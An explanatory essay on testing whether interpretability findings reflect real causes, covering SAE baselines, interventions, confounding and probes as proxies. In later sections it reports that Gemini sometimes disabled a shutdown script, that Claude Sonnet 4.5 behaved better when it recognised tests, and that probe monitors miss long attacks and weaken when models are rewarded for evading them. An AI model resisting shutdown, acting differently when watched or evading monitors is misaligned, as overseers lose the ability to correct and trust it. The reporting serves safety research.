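A method can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has this problem, since probes, attribution scores and sparse autoencoders can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

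In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples that activated it, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, these judgements were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones, particularly with larger models.

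A random network can still pass on information about which word it received, and a feature for a single word is easy to describe. But in later layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider variety of tokens, while the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something in a trained network, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing there.

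To apply this baseline to the anger feature, the researcher could train a dictionary on a randomized copy of the model and look for the feature that best predicts anger. The dictionary would probably include a feature for exclamation marks that predicts anger with the same 90% accuracy on natural messages. If so, the 90% accuracy would not be evidence that the original model had learned anything about anger.

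Random directions provide a second baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), some autoencoders had to keep the random directions they started with, and others could move each direction only slightly, to a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The paper compares these baselines with fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
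|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third measure, from the RAVEL benchmark, tests whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

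These results are less damaging than they look, because the closest matches mostly came from directions that could move. A direction that moves until its cosine with its starting point is 0.8 can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. The encoder was also free to learn in both versions. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against autoencoders, which seems right.

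The third baseline is a dictionary trained again from a different random seed (the number that sets its starting weights). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK dictionaries.

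Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than what Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and partly because only the features' output directions had to match, while Paulo and Belrose also compared encoder weights.

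Removing the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Yet the unstable features from different runs covered largely the same part of the activation space. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore be one of several ways to divide up something real, like the different coordinates for the vector (3, 1) in the earlier example.

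Testing whether a feature is stable across training runs requires starting the runs from different weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one type of autoencoder to a shared starting point. A proxy can also be stable. Exclamation marks are common in the training text, so a feature for them would probably appear in every run.

The researcher also has to account for the number of features searched. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and none is related to anger, testing each at p = 0.01 will produce about 164 false positives. If 400 features pass, up to about 164 of them, or 41%, could have passed by chance.

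The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000006. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries. To keep that share below 5%, the researcher sorts the p-values and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/16,384. For 400 features to pass, the 400th smallest p-value must be at most 0.0012. Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar applied to dictionary features, also limit the expected share of false discoveries. Alternatively, the researcher can use half of the data to choose one feature and test only that feature on the other half.

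None of these corrections would remove the exclamation-mark feature. Its association with anger is real, so a larger sample only makes its p-value smaller.

### Step 4: Intervene

Recorded activations alone can't show what a feature does to the output. Suppose one model's output is x₁, another's is x₁ + 5x₂, and x₂ is 0 on every recorded input. The recordings are identical, but raising x₂ by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and raises the second by 5. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, unless strong assumptions limit how the network can behave, no score that depends only on recorded activations and outputs determines the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a new direction. Such scores include correlations and probe weights.

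They also tested how well two methods predicted the effects of removing single features, using four pairs of model and dictionary. Gradients gave the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases where removal had an effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe did worse than guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active only on earlier ones. Gradients take little compute and are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but they can miss large effects when the output is flat near its current value.

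In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by an observational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much as removing the first. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates what can happen.

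The necessity test sets the anger feature to zero on angry messages and checks whether apologies become less likely. The sufficiency test raises the feature on calm messages to a level typical of angry ones and checks whether apologies become more likely. The feature may pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test if another feature also triggers apologies.

Each edit needs a control of similar size, such as removing another feature that is about as active on the same messages. The researcher should also measure side effects, because an edit that makes the model worse at everything will lower the probability of an apology even if the edited feature has nothing to do with anger.

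*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) combines these precautions. The researchers labelled each feature in four Pythia dictionaries with the next word that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. The method rejected all 16 meaningless features they made up to test it. They then removed strongly labelled features while the model ran on new text. A feature passed if removing it made the model worse at predicting the word in its label, and significantly more so than at predicting other words.

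Of 405 labelled features, 45% passed the intervention test, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half of the labelled features failed, even though the labelling method had passed its own test perfectly. Some of the features that failed may still matter, because other features can compensate for a missing one. The pass rate ranged from 24% to 58% across dictionaries.

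To judge whether an edit works well, it helps to know how well any edit could work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used supervised dictionaries for this comparison in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025). In their task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. To get a direction for each name, they averaged the activations over prompts where that name was the right answer and subtracted the overall average. They computed directions for the repeated name and for the order of the two names in the same way.

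The first two tests evaluate each dictionary as a whole. Sufficiency is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the activations. The preference averages about 3.3 logits in the intact model, so if it fell to 3.0, sufficiency would be 3.0/3.3 = 0.91. The necessity test removes the reconstructions and keeps only the average activation plus whatever the dictionary missed. Suppose this lowers the preference to 0.6, while keeping only the average lowers it to 0.3. The dictionary then accounts for 2.7 of the 3.0 logits that averaging removes, so necessity is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9.

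Next they edited a single attribute, such as the right answer, by removing one feature and adding another. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as when they inserted activations from a prompt that had the new attribute. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary could have one feature for every combination of both names and their order. Swapping two such features would change the answer, but it would also overwrite everything else.

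Dictionaries with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised ones, but TopK dictionaries and another recent type came close when trained on activations from the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's 2024 preprint of the same title had found that autoencoders fell short of the supervised dictionaries, so the newer designs changed the conclusion. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did significantly worse, which suggests that a test this specific can detect learning where broader benchmarks may not. Supervised dictionaries take work to build, because someone has to know the relevant attributes and have prompts that vary them. They are easiest to build for sentences that follow a template.

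Interventions can catch Rivals 2 and 3, in which other parts of the model produce the apology, but not Rival 1. If exclamation marks activate the feature and the feature produces apologies, the feature can pass every test in this step even though its label is wrong.

### Step 5: Borrow from epidemiology

Epidemiologists usually can't intervene, so they have developed ways to detect or limit confounding in observational data. Suppose people who take a vitamin have fewer heart attacks. If they also have fewer car accidents, which the vitamin can't prevent, they are probably more careful in general, and that may also explain why they have fewer heart attacks. Car accidents are a negative control outcome, which the suspected confounder affects but the exposure can't.

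*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) applies this idea to language models that play people in simulated experiments. Changing the experimental condition in the prompt may also change the kind of person the model plays. To check for this, the researchers ask the simulated people about stable traits, such as age, which the condition should not affect. If 30% are over 60 under one condition and 45% under the other, the experiment is comparing different people as well as different conditions. The two groups differ by 0.15 in total variation distance, which would be 0 if they matched.

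This method concerns a model's answers, and researchers do not appear to have used it in the same way on dictionary features. An activation in an earlier layer could serve as the control outcome, because a feature in layer 12 can't affect layer 4 at the same token. If the anger feature predicts some activation in layer 4 as well as it predicts the apology, the message could explain both associations. The closest existing test on features is the comparison with other words in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. It follows an intervention, so it detects general damage to the model rather than confounding.

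A negative control exposure is something that can't affect the outcome. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) explains that if an analysis still finds an effect of such an exposure after adjustment, the adjustment has probably left some confounding. In a language model that processes text from left to right, a feature's activation on a later token can't affect the prediction at an earlier one, so it could serve as a negative control exposure.

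Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain away a result. In the linear stroke example, the bias in smoking's coefficient was 0.47, which is the effect of U on stroke risk (0.5) times the difference in U between people one unit apart in smoking (0.94). The whole coefficient was 0.77, so the product would have to be that large to account for all of it. A critic can then judge whether such a strong common cause is believable.

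*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to make one of its estimated effects statistically insignificant. The confounder would have to explain at least 14% of the remaining variation in both the mediator and performance. The strongest control variable the researchers measured explained 8% of the variation in performance. They consider a confounder above the 14% threshold unlikely, but the comparison is reassuring only if they measured the most important variables. *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (2024) uses a similar analysis to find how much hidden confounding would reverse the sign of effects estimated from text.

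These studies concern causes in the world. When the question is about the model, researchers can often measure the bias instead of guessing how large it could be. Suppose the output is 2B, and feature B's activation is on average half of feature A's. A regression on A alone would predict that removing one unit of A lowers the output by 1, but removing it doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues use gradients to calculate this omitted-variable error in real models, along with errors that arise when the output is not linear or its sensitivity varies with the size of the edit.

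The third idea is Westreich and Greenland's advice to adjust for different variables when estimating each effect. Suppose feature C in layer 2 affects A in layer 4 and B in layer 8, A also affects B, and all three affect the output. To estimate A's total effect from recordings, the researcher should adjust for C but not for B, which is a mediator. To estimate B's effect, the researcher should adjust for both A and C. The order of the layers rules out many causal arrows, an advantage epidemiologists rarely have.

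The list would include thousands of other features and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether adjusting for all of these gives accurate effects for dictionary features, and intervening is usually easier. Separate adjustment sets would be most useful to someone who has saved activations but can't rerun the model. As in the stroke example, adjustment can't correct for an unmeasured common cause.

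### Step 6: Retest on a new distribution

A new random sample of customer messages would contain the same 90% agreement between anger and exclamation marks, so it would not expose the proxy. The researcher needs data in which the agreement probably fails, such as unpunctuated transcripts of phone calls. The feature would not activate on any of them, however angry the callers were.

The interventions also need repeating on new data. Joshi and colleagues describe cases where an ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test prompts, but the supposed mechanism doesn't hold up reliably on different ones. Retesting catches cues specific to the original data, including any nobody listed in Step 1. But it misses cues that work in both the original and new data, so several different sources of data are better than one large one.

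### Removing a proxy from a classifier

A researcher who has found a proxy may be able to remove it. Marks and colleagues call their method for this SHIFT. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the labels perfectly, so the data didn't indicate whether the classifier was supposed to learn gender or profession.

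The researchers used attribution scores to find 67 features that influenced the classifier, then looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted words associated with women, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

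| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier performs worst, and its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. After retraining on only the original, unbalanced data, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data.

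Human judgement worked well here. Marks and colleagues also tried removing the 55 features that most affected how well the classifier's output matched gender, using the balanced labels to find them. Accuracy for profession was the same as with human judgement, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%. They could not use human judgement to choose individual neurons, because almost none were interpretable.

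Gender did influence the original classifier's output, so the attribution scores correctly included it. Deciding that it should not count required knowing what the classifier was for. The experiment was also a favourable case, because the model was small and the cue was familiar enough for people to recognise from a feature's examples. Where balanced data exist, training on them is simpler, and in this experiment it did slightly better for the worst-performing group.

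### What each check costs

| Check | Error it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim, estimand and rivals | Evidence that answers a different question | A little time and knowledge of the data |
| Balanced texts and paraphrases | A feature that follows a cue instead of the concept | New labelled texts for each suspected cue |
| Random networks, random directions and other seeds | Scores that the method also produces without real learning, and features specific to one run | Training more dictionaries |
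| Correction for multiple tests | Associations due to chance | Missing some real but weak associations |
| Interventions with matched controls | Features that don't affect the output | Access to the model and many reruns |
| Negative controls, sensitivity analysis and separate adjustment | Associations due to a common cause | Assumptions about the causal diagram |
| New distribution | Cues that work only in the original data | Collecting and labelling different data |

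## When is a proxy good enough?

The checks in the previous section take work, and many uses of a probe or feature don't require it to be a cause. A falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, so a person can use it to decide whether to take an umbrella, but holding the needle still won't prevent the rain.

Using only causes as predictors can make predictions worse. In the earlier lung scan example, predicting pneumonia from age, the only cause, leaves an error variance of 1. Adding the shadow and the scarring lowers it to 0.2.

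Causal evidence takes a lot of work to gather, and even the results of a careful intervention may fit several explanations. If the decision would be the same under all of them, there is little reason to run more experiments.

### What each use requires

Economists use the term "prediction policy problem" for a decision that depends on a forecast. Slides from a 2026 conference of the NBER, a US economics research organisation, give the example of a judge who jails or releases a defendant before trial based on the predicted risk of flight or rearrest. The judge already knows that a jailed defendant can't flee, so only the risk is uncertain, and any stable predictor of it helps. If the judge could offer defendants free transport to court instead, the choice would depend on whether a lack of transport causes missed hearings.

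| Use | What it requires | Is a proxy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and monitoring | An association that holds wherever people use it | Yes |
| Finding hypotheses | A lead worth testing | Yes, until the test |
| Adjusting for a confounder | A variable that carries the confounder's information | Yes, if it carries nearly all of it |
| Steering or editing a model | A cause of the model's output | No |
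| Scientific or policy conclusions | A cause in the world | No |

The last two rows differ because a cause of the model's output, such as the letterhead on a patient's note, can be a proxy outside the model.

### Probes as monitors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads activations that Gemini, Google's language model, computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify every prompt. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% on test data, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Using Flash for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has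 since deployed probes based on this research.

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even if the probe misses many attacks. The selected probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and 26.25% of those that developed over several turns.

The probe only has to raise an alarm, so nobody needs to know whether the direction it uses affects Gemini's reply. But it must distinguish attacks from harmless questions about security. Kramár and colleagues therefore included such questions in the training data, which weakens the link between a prompt's subject and its intent. Their selected probe still raised false alarms on 6.71% of short harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so it probably relies partly on the subject.

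### Features as leads

A false lead does little damage if someone tests it before acting on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) look for concepts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and use the Lasso to select 20 of its features. One language model describes each feature in words, and another checks whether new texts contain the described concept. The final test uses these judgements and doesn't need the feature itself.

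They also prove a limit on how much predictive value can be lost between the feature and its description. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let a concept's score be the difference between the average outcome with the concept and without it. The description's score and the feature's score differ by at most

(1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the feature).

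Precision and recall measure how well the concept and the feature's activity coincide. Suppose the feature has a score of 0.20, precision and recall are both 0.95, and the concept and feature are each absent from 90% of texts. The scores of the feature and the described concept can then differ by at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so the concept's score is at least 0.14.

Movva and colleagues generated 60 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, and 45 were statistically significant on new texts. Three other methods produced 24, 23 and 20 significant hypotheses. For the speeches, the new method cost $1.29, compared with $0.19 for a topic model and $11.02 and $69.92 for two methods that used language models more heavily.

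One hypothesis is that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. The website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so a difference in clicks between two headlines is an effect of the headline. But it didn't randomise surprise itself, and a writer who adds "shocked" may change the rest of the headline too. The significance tests also came from one regression on all 20 concepts, including both being surprised and surprising events. Each coefficient is adjusted for the other 19 concepts, which may be part of the same effect, so reading it as the effect of its own concept risks the Table 2 fallacy.

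Some of the same researchers argue that SAEs are best at this kind of discovery. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe that the disappointing results come mostly from detecting or steering concepts that someone has already named. Simpler methods exist for those tasks, and an unreliable feature directly harms the result. When the concept is unknown, an SAE provides a list of candidates, and a later check can catch the unreliable ones. That seems right for false leads, but a check can't recover a concept that the SAE has no feature for. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that newer methods have improved steering with SAE features, so the division is not absolute.

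Other researchers have used SAEs in similar ways. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared the responses of language models, and one of its hypotheses was that Grok-4 asks users for more context much more often than GPT-5. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends generating many hypotheses, then testing them formally.

But testing on new texts doesn't remove confounding. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of the topic of national parks, which predicts a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states. Subtracting each state's average from both the feature and the outcome would leave only differences between politicians from the same state. Xu and colleagues do this for groups the researcher specifies and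 give rare groups more weight. In simulations where the relevant topics were rarest, this raised the F1 score for recovering the true differences from 0.23 to 0.53.

Xu and colleagues also asked experts to rate hypotheses from real data for helpfulness. The average rating rose from 2.50 to 3.10 out of 5, but the comparison covers only five hypotheses from each method, each rated by two experts. The researchers warn that their methods cannot correct for omitted variables or "make the resulting hypotheses causal claims".

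### Features as stand-ins for confounders

Adjusting for a confounder requires its information, which a proxy can supply. Suppose smoking C has variance 1, coffee drinking is C plus noise of variance 1, and heart risk is C plus noise. Coffee then has no effect on heart risk. The coefficient for coffee depends on what else is in the regression:

| Variable added to the regression | Coefficient for coffee |
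|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Interview answer about smoking (noise variance 1) | 0.33 |
| Nicotine stain score (noise variance 0.25) | 0.17 |
| True smoking | 0 |

Adjusting for the stains, which are only a proxy, removes two thirds of the bias, while adjusting for interview answers about the cause itself removes only one third.

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses dictionary features in the same way. For example, a news article's topic may influence both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it. Estimating how reading on a phone affects sharing then requires adjusting for the topic of the text.

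They tested the method on real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes, where the true effect was always 2. In one test, posts about computers had an 88% chance of treatment, compared with 50% for other posts, and their outcomes were 0.5 higher. The method was given the posts without their topic labels. It trained an SAE with 128 features and used the Lasso to select those that predicted treatment, adding more features until the remaining ones no longer improved the prediction. It then compared treated and untreated texts whose feature activations fell into the same ranges.

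| Hidden confounder | Bias, no adjustment | Bias, all features | Treated texts kept | Bias, selected features | Treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers or not | 0.153 | 0.036 | 0.29% | 0.031 | 15.25% |
| Religion or not | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.40% | 0.039 | 81.56% |
| Computers, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.021 | 0.30% | 0.027 | 4.77% |
| Five overlapping topics in EU laws | 0.286 | 0.034 | 0.25% | 0.031 | 0.42% |

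The features removed more than half of the bias in every case, but matching on all of them discarded over 99% of the treated texts, leaving fewer than 80 from a set of 18,331 posts. The simulation understates this problem because the effect was the same for every text. In real data, the effect could be unusual in the few matched texts.

Selecting features kept more of the posts but hardly helped with the EU laws. The selection was also unstable, choosing from 22 to 109 of the 128 features in different runs on the three-topic data. With the selected features, the confidence intervals for the posts contained the true effect in only 65% to 77% of runs.

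Zhong and colleagues also tried double machine learning, the method that corrected the advertising estimate in the subscription example. Its confidence intervals never contained the true effect, because they were narrow and centred on a biased estimate. For the EU laws, the bias was still 0.13. Adjusting for the raw embeddings instead of SAE features gave more bias than not adjusting.

Selection uses only the treatment, so it can keep features that are unrelated to the outcome and only make matches harder to find. The stopping test also can't detect a confounder that the dictionary never captured. One warning sign is when selection keeps nearly every feature, as it did with a 32-feature dictionary on the harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the dictionary is too small.

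### The pragmatic position and its critics

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends judging research by measurable "proxy tasks", tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. The team's advice on methods is "Just do what works." It spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs, but says it learned far more from practical tests, such as whether sparse probes work on unfamiliar data.

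*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

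Joshi and colleagues want claims about networks to be causal and identifiable, but they accept that practical success may be enough for exploration. For safety-critical uses, however, they write that "asking why something works, and when it will stop working is unavoidable". Success on a test supports a claim about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the test but fail at the goal. In the Sonnet example, one such explanation is that the subtracted direction contains something that itself causes misbehaviour. Nanda's team considers this unlikely but says it is important to check.

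Nanda's team and Joshi's team both cite the poor performance of sparse probes on unfamiliar data. Nanda's team took it as a reason to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Joshi's team argues that the training data did not determine which features should generalise, and that better data and constraints could fix this. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers found the failure only through a practical test. Guarantees of identifiability also depend on conditions that researchers have to check, such as whether concepts vary separately in the data.

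The two positions are closer than they sound, because Joshi and colleagues require different evidence for different tasks. Suppose a model represents a country's capital as c₁ and its language as c₂, but a dictionary returns the features c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂. A classifier can recover c₁ by averaging the two features. But raising only the first feature by 1 raises c₁ and c₂ by 0.5 each, which may be acceptable for steering the model towards a country in general but not for editing the capital alone.

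The pragmatists also run causal experiments, and these don't always involve examining activations. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. To test this, they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and Gemini then always complied.

The disagreement matters most when nobody can run a realistic test before deployment. Joshi and colleagues are right that past success is weak evidence in such cases, but a causal theory helps only if its assumptions still hold in the new setting.

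### When a proxy stops working

A change in the data can make a probe useless even when the concept is still present. The simplest Gemini probe averages a score over all the tokens in a prompt. After training on short prompts, it missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks in very long prompts. In a 900,000-token prompt where 900 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.001.

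A more flexible probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.34% but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe instead takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It missed only 3.03% of the long attacks after training on short prompts alone, so the network's activations already contained the information needed to detect most of them.

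*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes could work well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but often failed on a different kind, where the relation between activations and correctness had changed. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes for truthfulness became less accurate as the wording of statements became less typical.

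Some changes in the test data lower a classifier's score much more than others. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news classifier that had an average precision of 0.9995 (1 is a perfect ranking). This fell only to 0.9964 when the test articles came from a different period, but to 0.9475 when they covered different topics. The paper attributes the second fall entirely to worse ranking, but part of it may be because positive cases were rarer in that test, which also tends to lower average precision.

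A proxy also fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites experiments by Kumar in which changing only the style reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance. Training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

People can deliberately change a proxy without changing what it is meant to predict. Suppose a lender gives better credit scores to people with a certain brand of phone. Applicants can switch phones without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender scores applicants' existing debts instead, they can improve their scores by paying off debts, which also makes them more likely to repay.

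A probe may become unreliable after further training even if it reads a direction that affects the output, because training can move the computation to directions the probe doesn't read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner which found that monitors reading individual tokens became highly vulnerable once a model was rewarded for evading them. A developer who wants to keep using a probe as a monitor therefore has good reason not to train the model against it.
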